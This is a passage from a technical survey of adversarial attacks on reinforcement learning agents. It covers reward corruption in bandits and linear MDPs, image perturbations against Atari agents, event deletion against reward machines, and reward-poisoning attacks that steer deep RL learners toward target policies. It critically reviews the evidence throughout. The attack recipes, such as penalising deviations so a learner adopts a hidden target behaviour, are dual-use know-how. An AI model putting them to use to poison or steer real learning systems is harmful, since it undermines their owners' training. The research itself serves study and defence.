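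*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) counts only the changes to rewards that the learner receives, which are the changes the attacker actually has to make. A bandit is a decision problem in which actions bring rewards but have no effect on future states. In the paper's version, the expected reward is a weighted sum of d features. A learner that knows the total change C in advance can hold its regret over K rounds to order d√K + dC. A learner that does not know C faces a trade-off. If its regret without corruption is close to the best possible, an adversary can make its regret proportional to K with total changes of order √K. A learner that accepts regret of order K^0.75 without corruption may be able to withstand more. After a million rounds, √K is 1,000 and K^0.75 is about 32,000, so the extra protection adds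 considerable regret even when nobody attacks. The trade-off arises because a good learner rarely tests unpromising actions, so an attacker can steer it with few changes. Testing those actions more often loses reward, but it forces the attacker to alter the result of each test.

*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that in some environments, a learner that builds a model of the environment has an expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64, even if it knows C. Here d measures the environment's complexity.

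The learner designed by He and colleagues protects itself by giving less weight to rewards from situations where it has little data, since one false reward can move its estimates furthest there. Many learners designed for rewards that change adversarially instead give more weight to rewards from unlikely actions. They divide each reward by the probability of the action that earned it, to make up for how rarely they choose some actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that this can greatly magnify the reward from an unlikely action. If the probability was 0.01, the learner multiplies the reward, including any tampering, by 100.

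Rarely chosen actions also explain why the share of corrupted rewards can be misleading. The attack on action A alters at most 1% of all rewards in the first million steps and 0.1% in the first 100 million. But every reward the learner receives for A is false, so it has no true data with which to correct its estimate. The guarantee from Maity and Mitra still holds because their learner keeps trying every action. To mislead it about A, the attacker would have to keep corrupting a fixed share of all the rewards the learner receives.

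### Environments that resist attack

An environment can also resist attack because the learner's estimates for different actions depend on each other. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three actions, whose features are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). An action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its two features. Both true weights are 1, so the actions have expected rewards of 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose (0, 1).

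To keep the cost low, the attacker has to leave that action's reward at 1, which fixes the weight on the second feature at 1. If the learner's estimate of the other weight is w, it predicts rewards of 2 + w and 2 − w for the other two actions. Lowering one prediction raises the other, so at least one is always 2 or more, and the learner never settles on the target. Without the third action the attack would be easy, because w = −2 lowers the prediction for (1, 2) to 0.

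This protection works only if the learner uses the features. If it kept a separate average for each action, an attacker could mislead it about each one independently. Wang and colleagues show that ordinary bandits, whose actions have no features in common, can always be attacked with a small total change to the rewards.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) extend the test to sequences of decisions. They study the *linear Markov decision process*, in which every state-action pair has d features. At each step of an episode, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. The Q-values are therefore also weighted sums of the features, so the learner only needs to estimate d weights per step. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair.

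Their test is a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. It searches over false reward weights for the largest margin, ε, that satisfies three constraints:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under the false rewards exceeds every other action's by at least ε.
- In those same states, the target action's false reward equals its true reward, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows the target policy.
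- The false reward weights at each step, taken as a vector, have a length of at most √d. The true weights obey the same limit, which keeps the attacker from using arbitrarily large penalties.

If the largest possible margin is positive, the attacker delivers the false rewards whenever the learner deviates or reaches a state that the target policy never visits. The learner then faces a consistent environment in which the target policy is best. Each deviation adds at least ε to the learner's regret, so a no-regret learner deviates less and less often, and the total cost grows more slowly than T.

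If the largest margin is negative, at least one no-regret learner resists every attack that uses limited tampering. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that such an attack succeeds against LSVI-UCB, a learner that fits the weights by regression and adds a bonus for actions it is uncertain about. The learner would then follow the target policy in nearly every episode and collect so many true rewards for the target actions that the tampering could not outweigh them. Its estimates for those actions would become accurate, and since it keeps choosing them, it must rate them at least as highly as the alternatives. Its estimates would therefore provide false reward weights that meet all three constraints with a margin of zero or more, which contradicts the assumption that the largest margin is negative. The paper calls the learner standard, but the proof modifies it by adding a growing penalty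 that pulls the weights towards zero, which raises its regret bound to order T^0.75.

An environment with a margin of exactly zero also counts as resistant, because the definition requires the target action to be strictly best and the attacker can achieve only a tie.

The researchers report that their test gives −0.1 for the two-state example, which is the target policy's 0.5 minus the alternative's 0.6. That figure assumes that rewards stay between 0 and 1 and that episodes can start in either state. The √d limit alone would not make the example resistant. With four state-action pairs, it allows the vector of false rewards to have a length of up to 2, which is enough to include a reward of −1 for switching. In the tabular case, then, all the resistance comes from limits on the size of rewards. The shared features of a linear model can provide resistance even without such limits, as in the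 three-action bandit.

The paper also gives a two-stage attack for an attacker who does not know the environment's parameters. For about √T episodes, the attack steers the learner towards the target policy and collects data. It then uses the data to set fixed penalties for deviations. Its total cost is of order T^0.75 under many conditions, including a particular type of learner. If the procedure reports that the environment is not attackable, this construction has failed, but another attack might still work.

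### Tests on learned linear models

Few realistic tasks are linear in any obvious set of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used contrastive representation learning to train a neural network to find features that make a task approximately linear. Training is partly random, so repeated runs on one task gave different linear models. Some were classed as attackable by the test and others as resistant. The researchers collected 100 models of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model.

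The target policies were visibly wrong behaviours. Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, had to run backwards; the car in MountainCar had to climb the wrong hill; the pendulum had to stay at 90 degrees instead of upright; and the agent in FrozenLake, a small grid world, had to miss its goal. To test each prediction, the researchers fitted a straight line to the attacker's cumulative cost over the first 500 episodes and checked whether later costs fell below it. They also checked whether the learner showed the target behaviour most of the time. The table gives the percentage of models that matched the prediction.

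| Task | Attackable: cost fell below the line | Attackable: target behaviour appeared | Resistant: cost did not fall below the line | Resistant: target behaviour did not appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |

The match is close, and the learners had no special defences. But the evidence is weaker for the resistant models than for the attackable ones, because the failures show only that one particular attack did not work. The cost check is also lenient, since a total that bends slightly below a straight line could still grow almost in proportion to training time. In FrozenLake, any learner that failed to reach the goal counted as showing the target behaviour, even if the attack had only disrupted its learning.

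The larger limitation is that the test classifies learned models, not the task itself. The same Half-Cheetah task produced both attackable and resistant models. To get enough of each kind, the researchers stopped some training runs early and tuned settings by hand, and they note that the models become more alike as training converges. A model may therefore be labeled resistant partly because its training was incomplete. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the test as accurately predicting attack success in the original environments, where its guarantees may not hold.

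A separate experiment on small synthetic environments measured how errors in the model affect the label. With the strongest noise in the reward weights, the test kept the right label for at least 98% of environments whose margin was clearly positive or clearly negative. When the margin was within 0.1 of zero, accuracy fell to 60%. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed a label, but even a little noise in the features often did. This sensitivity to feature noise is a serious weakness for deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns the features and nobody knows the correct ones.

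### What counts as infeasible

These papers use similar language for different kinds of failure.

| Work | Limit on the attacker | Meaning of a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each change is at most Δ | The attacker cannot keep the target policy in place at any total cost |
| Rangi and colleagues | Rewards stay in their natural range, and target actions keep their true rewards in every state | No permitted false rewards make the target policy strictly best in every state |
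| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues | Total cost grows more slowly than T | At least one no-regret learner cannot be steered to the target policy in nearly all episodes |
| He and colleagues | Total change is at most C | The learner's average loss of true reward goes to zero |

An attacker willing to alter rewards on every step can still succeed in the two-state example where Rangi and colleagues' reward-only attacker fails. Raising the reward for staying in state 1 from 0.25 to 0.35, and cutting the reward for switching to 0, gives the target policy 0.7 against 0.6 for the alternative. All delivered rewards stay within the natural range. The attacker must change the reward by 0.1 on every step the learner stays in state 1, so the total change grows large over a long training run but may be acceptable in a short one.

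The two papers also differ in the behaviour an attack must produce. Rangi and colleagues require the target action to look best in every state, including states the learner never reaches. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues consider only the states that the target policy visits. An attack could therefore fail the stricter standard and still control everything the learner does in practice.

A bound on regret limits how much reward the learner loses but does not otherwise constrain what it does, so it offers no protection when the target policy earns as much true reward as the best one. For example, an attacker could make a recommender system favour one of two equally popular products without causing any regret.

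## Experiments that perturb what the agent sees

The proofs so far concern attackers who alter rewards. In 2017, four papers tested attacks on deep reinforcement learning that instead altered the images the agent sees. Later reward attacks use some of the same tactics, and at least one paper mistakenly cites all four as reward attacks.

### Perturbing every frame

By 2017, researchers knew that a small, calculated change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, published that year, Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested whether such changes would also mislead game-playing agents. They trained agents on four Atari games using DQN and two algorithms that learn the policy directly, TRPO and A3C. After training, with the policies fixed, the attacker altered every frame before it reached the network.

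The main tool in these experiments, the fast gradient sign method, computes how each pixel affects the agent's preference for its top-ranked action. It then shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that weakens this preference. These shifts add up across the network's input, which is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If the preference were a weighted sum of these numbers, shifting each by 0.001 would have about the same effect as switching 28 typical pixels between black and white.

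In many cases, ε = 0.001 cut the average score over ten episodes by half or more. Ordinary 8-bit images have brightness steps of about 0.004, so storing an altered frame in that format would erase the change. An attacker would need access to the processed numbers inside the system, not just to the screen. Another version concentrated the same total change on a few pixels, which was easier to see but did the most damage at a given ε. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one.

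The attacker didn't need access to the victim's network. Perturbations computed using a separate agent trained on the same game also lowered the victim's score, though by less than those computed using the victim's network. In most games, the drop was still significant when the two agents had learned with different algorithms.

### Choosing when to strike

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) called perturbing the agent's observations at every time step the *uniform attack*, and objected that it wastes effort and is easier to detect. In Pong, for example, the agent's actions hardly matter while the ball is far from its paddle.

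Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the agent's own estimates to decide when to attack. An A3C agent learns to predict how much reward it can expect from its current state. Their *value-guided attack* on a Pong agent altered a frame only when this prediction was above 1.4, which happened when the agent was close to scoring. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and did far more harm than altering every tenth frame, or about 125 per episode.

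Lin and colleagues' *strategically timed attack* looks at how strongly the agent prefers one action over another:

c(s) = probability of the most likely action − probability of the least likely action

The attacker computes c, the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions. For a DQN agent, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities. If an agent would move up, stay or move down with probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, c is 0.86. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, c is only 0.03. When c passes a chosen threshold, the attacker alters the frame so that the agent's least favoured action looks best. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step.

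In principle, the preference gap seems a better guide to when to attack. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle in Pong, the agent's expected reward is high but its actions can't change the outcome, so a value-guided attacker would waste perturbations there. But the gap is only a proxy, because an agent can strongly prefer one action even when the choice matters little. Neither paper tested the other's rule, and Kos and Song's evidence comes from a single game.

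### Luring an agent to a chosen state

In Lin and colleagues' *enchanting attack*, the attacker steers the agent toward a particular state, such as a collision. The attacker first trains a model to predict future video frames from a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and samples again around those. Next, the attacker alters the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence. The attacker replans after each step from the state the agent actually reached, so one failed perturbation does not ruin the attack.

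With targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the video predictions less accurate.

These figures are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could cause a specific disaster. The researchers chose targets by letting the agent play for a while and then taking random actions, so every target was reachable and none was selected for being harmful. They also judged success by the distance between images, which changes little when a small object is in the wrong place.

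### Interfering while the agent learns

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a DQN while it was still learning Pong. Their attacker could change the pixels but not the score, and did not know the learner's network. The *policy induction attack* works as follows:

1. Before the learner starts, the attacker trains another agent to lose at Pong. This agent supplies the behaviour to induce.
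2. The attacker sets up a replica of the learner's network and trains it on the learner's experience.
3. At each step, the attacker asks the losing agent what it would do in the next state, and alters that state's frames until the replica prefers the same action.
4. The learner receives the altered frames together with the true score.

In a preliminary test, more than 70% of the perturbations designed for one network also affected a second network trained on the same experience. In the main experiment, the attacked learner's reward soon fell below that of an unattacked learner and stayed there. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), which presents the attack as its authors' earlier work, reports that the two rewards diverged at 12 epochs of training.

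Altered frames can corrupt learning even when every reward is true. In the first worked example of Q-learning, subtracting 0.5 from the reward lowered the target from 0.62 to 0.12. An altered image of the next state would have about the same effect if it lowered the learner's highest value estimate for that state from 0.80 to 0.24.

The attacker kept altering frames throughout the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the learner's having learned a bad policy and how much from the images misleading it at that moment. Testing it afterwards on clean frames would have separated the two. The induced policy was simply to lose, so the result is closer to an untargeted attack than the name suggests.

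True rewards also give the learner a chance to recover, because it can learn from the penalty when the attacker's preferred action loses a point. An attacker who controlled the rewards could falsify that penalty. A follow-up, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), studied attacks that perturb each observation only with some probability. According to *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022), the 2017 paper found that DQN agents with standard training can recover from such intermittent attacks and adapt to them.

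### What these attacks leave unchanged

None of the four papers changes the reward that the environment computes. If a Pong agent misses the ball because its observations were perturbed, it loses a point as it would for any other miss, so its lower score is still accurate.

Three of the papers also leave the policy itself intact. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that altering what a fixed agent observes amounts to replacing its policy with a different one. The replacement ends when the attack does. Behzadan and Munir's attack does change the policy itself, because the learner trains on the altered frames.

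Later papers have confused these distinctions. The introduction to Sarkar and colleagues' paper on reward delays cites all four as manipulation of the reward stream. Its related-work section correctly describes them as changing the perceived state, but says that all four act on a fixed policy. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* mistakenly describes Kos and Song's work as an attack on training. Counting these results as evidence about reward tampering overstates how much such evidence existed in 2017.

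The word "timing" causes similar confusion. In a strategically timed attack, the attacker chooses when to alter what the agent sees. It might alter the frame just before the ball reaches the paddle, and if the agent loses a point as a result, the loss registers at the usual time. A timing attack on rewards changes when a reward arrives. The agent sees every frame correctly and returns the ball, but its point comes several steps late. An attacker can combine the two by choosing which rewards to delay.

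### Hiding events from a reward machine

One later attack falls between perturbing observations and perturbing rewards. Some tasks give a reward only when the agent completes steps in the right order. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses an example in which an agent earns 1 for visiting the coffee machine and then the office, and 0 otherwise. The agent's position alone cannot determine the reward, so a *reward machine* tracks its progress using a small set of states, one for each stage of the task. A detector reports events such as reaching the coffee machine, and these reports move the reward machine from stage to stage and determine the reward. The agent can also use the current stage as a memory of what it has done.

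Nodari's (2023) master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *blinding attacks*, in which an attacker intercepts the detector's reports and deletes some of them. If the attacker deletes the coffee report, the reward machine has no record of the coffee when the agent reaches the office, so it computes a reward of 0 instead of 1. The agent still sees its surroundings correctly and nobody has edited a reward, but the agent is now working towards the wrong reward.

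Nodari attacked agents after training, when they no longer learned from rewards. The attack did damage because the agents had a separate Q-network for each stage and kept using the wrong one. The same deletion during training would teach the agent that fetching coffee earns nothing, which would make it a reward attack, but Nodari did not test this.

The tests used three small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to press a button and find a cookie; in the second, open two doors with keys; and in the third, read an instruction and collect the matching symbol. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in all 1,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes they failed under attack, with the percentage of reports altered in brackets where Nodari measured it.

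| Attack | Cookie World | Keys World | Symbol World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete events at random, with 50% probability at each step | 12 | 59 | 0 |
| Always delete one chosen report | 80 (89) | 100 (100) | 70 (99) |
| Always block one chosen change of stage | 100 (73) | 100 (64) | 12 (73) |
| Block that change the first time only | 0 (3) | 66 (0.2) | 0 (0.6) |

The most striking result comes from a single agent in Keys World, which failed 66% of the time even though the attacker deleted less than one report per episode on average. Nodari discarded the other nine agents because their policies depended on random movements to get them unstuck. Ten more agents, trained with extra rewards for progress through the stages, failed only 4% of the time under the same attack. The extra rewards may have made them more robust, or the single agent may have been unusually fragile.

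A deletion does less damage when the agent gets another chance. In Cookie World, the agent can press the button again, so hiding the first press has no lasting effect. Symbol World has nine possible instructions, each with its own stage. Blocking the change to one of these stages affects about one episode in nine, which matches the 12% failure rate.

Most of the successful attacks altered well over half of all reports, which would be hard to conceal. The attacker must also know the reward machine's current state to block a particular change of stage.

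Parac and colleagues have since developed a method for detectors that make mistakes. The agent estimates the probability that the event occurred, rather than trusting each report, and keeps a probability for each stage. Across several kinds of detector noise, it performed about as well as methods that used hand-built reward machines. The method defends against accidental errors, but this does not guarantee robustness to an attacker who always hides the same crucial event, because those errors follow a consistent pattern.

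### Where observation attacks stand now

Observation attacks remain among the most studied in deep reinforcement learning. In a 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues found that most attacks perturb the state and relatively few target rewards or actions. Newer methods need less access to the victim than those of 2017. For example, one attack in the survey uses imitation to steer robots and simulated cars towards a target behaviour without access to the victim's policy. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, describes attacks that are harder to detect because their perturbations stay consistent from frame to frame.

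Defences have improved too, but several early ones failed against stronger attackers. Kos and Song found that retraining an agent on perturbed frames made it more resilient, even to larger perturbations than it had trained on, but warned that other attacks might still fool it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a similar problem with later defences that kept the policy from changing sharply when the input changed slightly. Alternately training the agent and an adversary that also learns can produce more robust policies. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the adversary's strength must be chosen carefully because perturbations compound over an episode. If they are too strong, the task becomes unsolvable, and if they are too weak, the agent gains little robustness.

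Recent work has also tested agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, notes that most earlier studies do not explain which parts of the model allow an attack to succeed.

### What reward attacks have in common with them

Attacking selectively is the idea that carries over most directly to rewards. Adaptive reward attacks also rely on the learner's estimates, and some attackers choose which training updates to poison. Like the enchanting attack, Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack steers the agent through intermediate states, but its attacker has to teach each step through rewards rather than just show a misleading image. The losing agent that Behzadan and Munir use as a model for the learner closely resembles a target policy.

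Near-invisible perturbations do not carry over from observations to rewards. A frame contains thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large effect. A reward is a single number, so in one Q-learning update, changing it by Δ moves the target by exactly Δ. To have a large effect, a reward attacker must make a large change, repeat a small one many times, or change when the reward arrives rather than its value.

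## Experiments that change reward values during training

An attacker who can make only limited changes to rewards has to choose which ones to change. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tested several ways of choosing them in attacks on deep reinforcement learning. Some attackers simulate the learner to find out when it is easiest to mislead, while others know nothing about the learner and simply penalize certain actions. In the few direct comparisons, the simpler attacks did at least as well, but the designers of the simpler attacks ran those comparisons.

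### Finding the updates that are easiest to move

Sun and colleagues (2020) attacked PPO and other policy-gradient learners. Their attack, Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison (VA2C-P), intercepts each batch of experience before the learner uses it. The attacker may tamper with only C of the K updates in training. Within one update, the root-mean-square change to the rewards may not exceed a limit, ε. For each batch, the attacker does the following:

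1. It imitates the learner. A white-box attacker copies the current policy. A black-box attacker cannot see the policy, so it trains a copy on the same data.
2. It trains a critic, a network that estimates how much reward the learner can expect from each state. The learner's own estimates go wrong once it trains on false rewards, but the attacker sees the true ones.
3. It searches for altered rewards, within the limit ε, that would make the learner's next policy as bad as possible.
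4. It simulates the update twice, with true and with altered rewards, and measures how far apart the two resulting policies are.
5. It delivers the altered rewards only if this distance is large compared with those of earlier batches. With 200 updates left and 50 attacks still to spend, the distance has to rank in the top quarter.

The third step relies on the critic. Suppose an action was better than average by 2, and the learner currently takes it half the time. If the update raises its probability to 0.6, the action contributes (0.6 ÷ 0.5) × 2 = 2.4 to the attacker's estimate of how good the next policy is. If altered rewards lower the probability to 0.4, the contribution drops to 1.6. The attacker adjusts the rewards to minimize the average of all such terms.

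The attacker can use calculus to find how each reward affects a simple learner's update, but for PPO the attacker changes one reward slightly at a time and simulates the update again. A batch of 1,000 rewards therefore needs 1,000 simulated updates for each small improvement to the attack. The attacker still looks only one update ahead, because the learner has not yet gathered the experience it will use in later updates.

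Sun and colleagues tested four algorithms: vanilla policy gradient, A2C, ACKTR and PPO. The five tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and controlling three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah). They averaged all results over ten random seeds. VA2C-P lowered the learner's reward more than random tampering did. In almost all cases, it also lowered reward more than a version that altered rewards in the same way but attacked randomly chosen updates, so choosing when to attack helped, as did choosing how to alter the rewards.

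Random tampering often had little effect, and sometimes it increased the reward the learner earned. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of the environment and the delay between actions and their consequences. A false reward that pushes the learner away from one good action may push it towards a better one. Coping with random changes to rewards is therefore very weak evidence that a learner is robust.

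The black-box version also worked, though less well. It is only loosely black-box, because the attacker must know which algorithm the learner uses to simulate its updates. In a separate test, the attack also substantially cut the reward of soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer. In that test, the attacker could rewrite each small batch as the learner drew it, and tampered with every update.

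VA2C-P can also teach learners a specific behavior chosen by the attacker. In CartPole and LunarLander, it taught them to always move right. An adapted version of Behzadan and Munir's attack on observations, tested for comparison, mostly failed even with much larger perturbations. An altered observation might raise the target action's probability to 0.51, which would be enough to control a learner that always takes its top-ranked action. But a policy-gradient learner picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it would still do something else 49% of the time.

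### Training the learner in a false environment

The attacker in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes up a fixed false reward function and delivers rewards from it, without simulating anything. The researchers call this an adversarial MDP (Markov decision process) attack. The learner faces a consistent environment with the wrong rewards, and the researchers assume that any efficient learner will find a nearly optimal policy for that environment and follow it most of the time. This assumption resembles the no-regret guarantee in the proofs about the total change to rewards, but nobody has proved it for most deep learners.

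The attacker wants a false environment whose best policy performs badly under the true rewards. The attacker also wants to leave the rewards for that policy's actions unchanged, to limit the total change to the rewards.

The simplest attack changes rewards by a constant amount at random steps. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, and one policy earns 80 per episode while another earns 30. An attacker who subtracts 5 on a random 20% of steps lowers both totals by about 100, to about −20 and −70. The first policy still earns about 50 more, so the attack doesn't change which policy the learner should favor.

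Shifting every reward by the same constant can corrupt learning if episodes vary in length. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls. Subtracting 1.1 from every reward gives a 200-step episode a return of −20 and a 10-step episode a return of −1, so the learner does better by dropping the pole quickly. Adding a positive constant would strengthen the incentive to keep the pole up.

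The two stronger attacks start with a randomly generated policy. The *action-evasion attack* penalises the learner for choosing the policy's action, which rules out one arbitrary action in each state. In a maze with many crossroads and one correct route, this will probably block a necessary turn. In an open space, the learner can walk around the forbidden moves. The *action-inducing attack* works better there because it penalises every action except the policy's, and a learner following a random policy is unlikely to reach the exit. (The printed formula for this attack has the wrong sign and would reward deviations, but in both the explanation and the theorem, the change is a penalty.) When there are only two actions, as in CartPole, forbidding one is the same as inducing the other.

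When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the attacker penalises actions that are either within a certain distance of the random policy's action or farther away.

### How much damage a few large penalties did

The 2022 experiments covered eight tasks. Two variants of DQN learned CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot, where the learner picks from a short list of actions. DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO learned to control four simulated robots with continuous actions. Depending on the task, the attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of training steps. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and recorded the best policy the learner found at any point.

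The table gives the best scores for Hopper, a one-legged robot, when the attacker could change a reward by 25. Without an attack, TD3 reached 3,502 and SAC 3,496.

| Learner | Steps altered | Random times | Action evasion | Action inducing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| TD3 | 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 |
| TD3 | 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 |
| SAC | 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
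| SAC | 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| SAC | 2% | 3,492 | 55 | 2,901 |

The action-evasion attack kept TD3 from ever learning to hop properly by falsifying only 1% of its rewards. The attacker had to stop once it reached that limit. Either the learner had given up the penalised actions by then, or it never recovered. Both algorithms learn from a replay buffer, which may have kept the false rewards in use long after the attack ended.

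SAC was harder to disrupt at the same share. The spread across its ten runs under action evasion was 1,134, about half the mean, so the attack probably ruined some runs and left others almost untouched. (The paper calls this figure a variance, but its size makes sense only as a standard deviation.) The action-inducing attack did less damage with a 2% allowance than with 1% against both learners, so more tampering does not reliably cause more damage.

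Action evasion did far more harm than action inducing to DDPG on HalfCheetah, but action inducing did more to duelling DQN on MountainCar. Both were largely ineffective against duelling DQN on LunarLander. The researchers suggest that this learner may not meet their assumption of efficient learning. If so, a learner could resist the attack simply because it learns the false environment slowly too.

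Another attack reversed the sign of rewards until the attacker's allowance ran out. With an allowance of 1% of steps, TD3 still reached 3,157 on Hopper and SAC 3,521, about the same as with random tampering. Reversing every reward would make the worst policy look best, but the attacker would have to keep doing it for as long as training continued.

These attacks change few rewards, but by large amounts. In Hopper, the best policies earn about 4 per step, so a penalty of 25 can turn a reward of 4 into −21. Across the eight tasks, the largest permitted change was between 3.3 and 6.7 times the range of average rewards per step. A check on the range of rewards would probably catch many of the penalties. The researchers also limited the total change per episode. They describe this limit as smaller than the gap between the best and worst possible returns, but in MountainCar the listed limit was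 200 and the gap was 100.

Both attacks had little effect when the penalty was small. The damage grew with the penalty and then levelled off, presumably once the learner had stopped taking the penalised actions. This pattern is consistent with the thresholds in the proofs.

### Evasion against VA2C-P

The 2022 researchers compared their action-evasion attack with the black-box version of VA2C-P. They used Sun and colleagues' code and limits, with PPO learning to control a simulated swimmer. They measured the average reward per episode over all of training, not the best policy's reward.

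| Attack | Average reward per episode |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.07 |
| VA2C-P | 25.49 |
| Action evasion, random policy | 14.75 |
| Action evasion, medium policy | 7.08 |
| Action evasion, expert policy | −2.16 |

The last two versions penalise the actions a competent policy would take, so the attacker must already have such a policy. Even the version with a random policy did about three times as much damage as VA2C-P, and it took 136 seconds of computing, compared with 7,050 for VA2C-P.

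Surprisingly, VA2C-P, which simulates the learner, did worse than an attacker that picks at random which actions to punish. One likely reason is that VA2C-P plans each update separately, while a fixed penalty misleads the learner in the same way every time. But the comparison covered only one task and one algorithm, and PPO learned much less in Sun and colleagues' code than in the implementation that the 2022 researchers used elsewhere. Those researchers warn that implementation details can greatly change results.

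### Steering a learner towards a chosen policy

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) turns the same idea into a targeted attack. The attacker chooses a target policy and subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the learner departs from it:

delivered reward = true reward − Δ × distance between the learner's action and the target action

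The distance between the learner's action and the target action ranges from 0 to 1. For discrete actions, it is 0 for the target and 1 for any other action. For continuous actions, it grows gradually, so the learner can work out which way to move. An alternative design that applied the full penalty to every action outside a neighbourhood of the target worked much less well. If the neighbourhood is small, the learner rarely finds it, and if it is large, the learner can stay inside it without doing what the attacker wants.

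The paper calls this the adaptive target attack, although the penalty never depends on what the learner has learned so far.

The researchers used random, medium, and expert target policies, with the expert performing as well as a good learner could. The table shows the average distance between the learner's actions and the target's over all of training, including the early period before the attack took effect. For Acrobot and CartPole, this distance is the share of steps on which the learner did not take the target action.

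| Task and learner | Target | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Average change per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot, double duelling DQN | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Acrobot, double duelling DQN | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| CartPole, duelling DQN | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| CartPole, duelling DQN | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopper, DDPG | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
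| Hopper, DDPG | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Walker2d, SAC | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

The learner followed random target policies more closely than expert ones in all four tasks, although random policies perform worst. How easy a behaviour is to learn seems to matter more here than how much true reward is lost by following it.

The paper describes the attacker's allowance as very limited, which fits Acrobot but not Walker2d. An expert Walker2d policy earns 4,622 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps, or roughly 4.6 per step. The attack changed rewards by an average of 9.0 per step, about twice the expert's reward. The 1% attack on Hopper changed rewards by an average of at most 0.25 per step, but it only had to make the learner fail.

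The researchers argue that an attacker might want to teach an expert policy because a high-scoring policy can still include behaviour its owner does not want, and its good score would help hide that behaviour.

In other experiments, the attacker's budget ran out before training ended. The learner drifted away from the target only slowly, because it seldom tried the actions whose true rewards would have corrected its estimates. An attack that also increased rewards for target actions used up its budget much sooner. The learner then received true rewards for the actions it was taking, which contradicted what it had learned, and it quickly abandoned the target. Changing rewards only when the learner deviated from the target therefore made the effects last longer, in addition to limiting the total change as the proofs show.

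When the penalty was too small, the learner's actions were about as far from the target as with no attack. On the swimmer, where the target was to always output the same action, the fixed-penalty attack was about as effective as VA2C-P and again ran about 50 times faster.

### Using reinforcement learning to find an attack

Zhang and colleagues (2020) treated the attack as a separate learning problem, with a TD3 agent as the attacker. At each step, the attacker observes the victim's state, action, true reward and entire Q-table, then chooses how much to add to the reward, up to the per-step bound Δ. Its penalty at each step is the total amount by which the wrong actions still look better than the target actions.

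In four experiments, the TD3 attacker on its own never achieved all the target actions. The experiments used rows of 6 and 12 states, and a 10 × 10 grid with two different target policies. The attacker learned to attack the states that the victim visited often but failed to discover the rest, probably because its random exploration seldom led the victim there.

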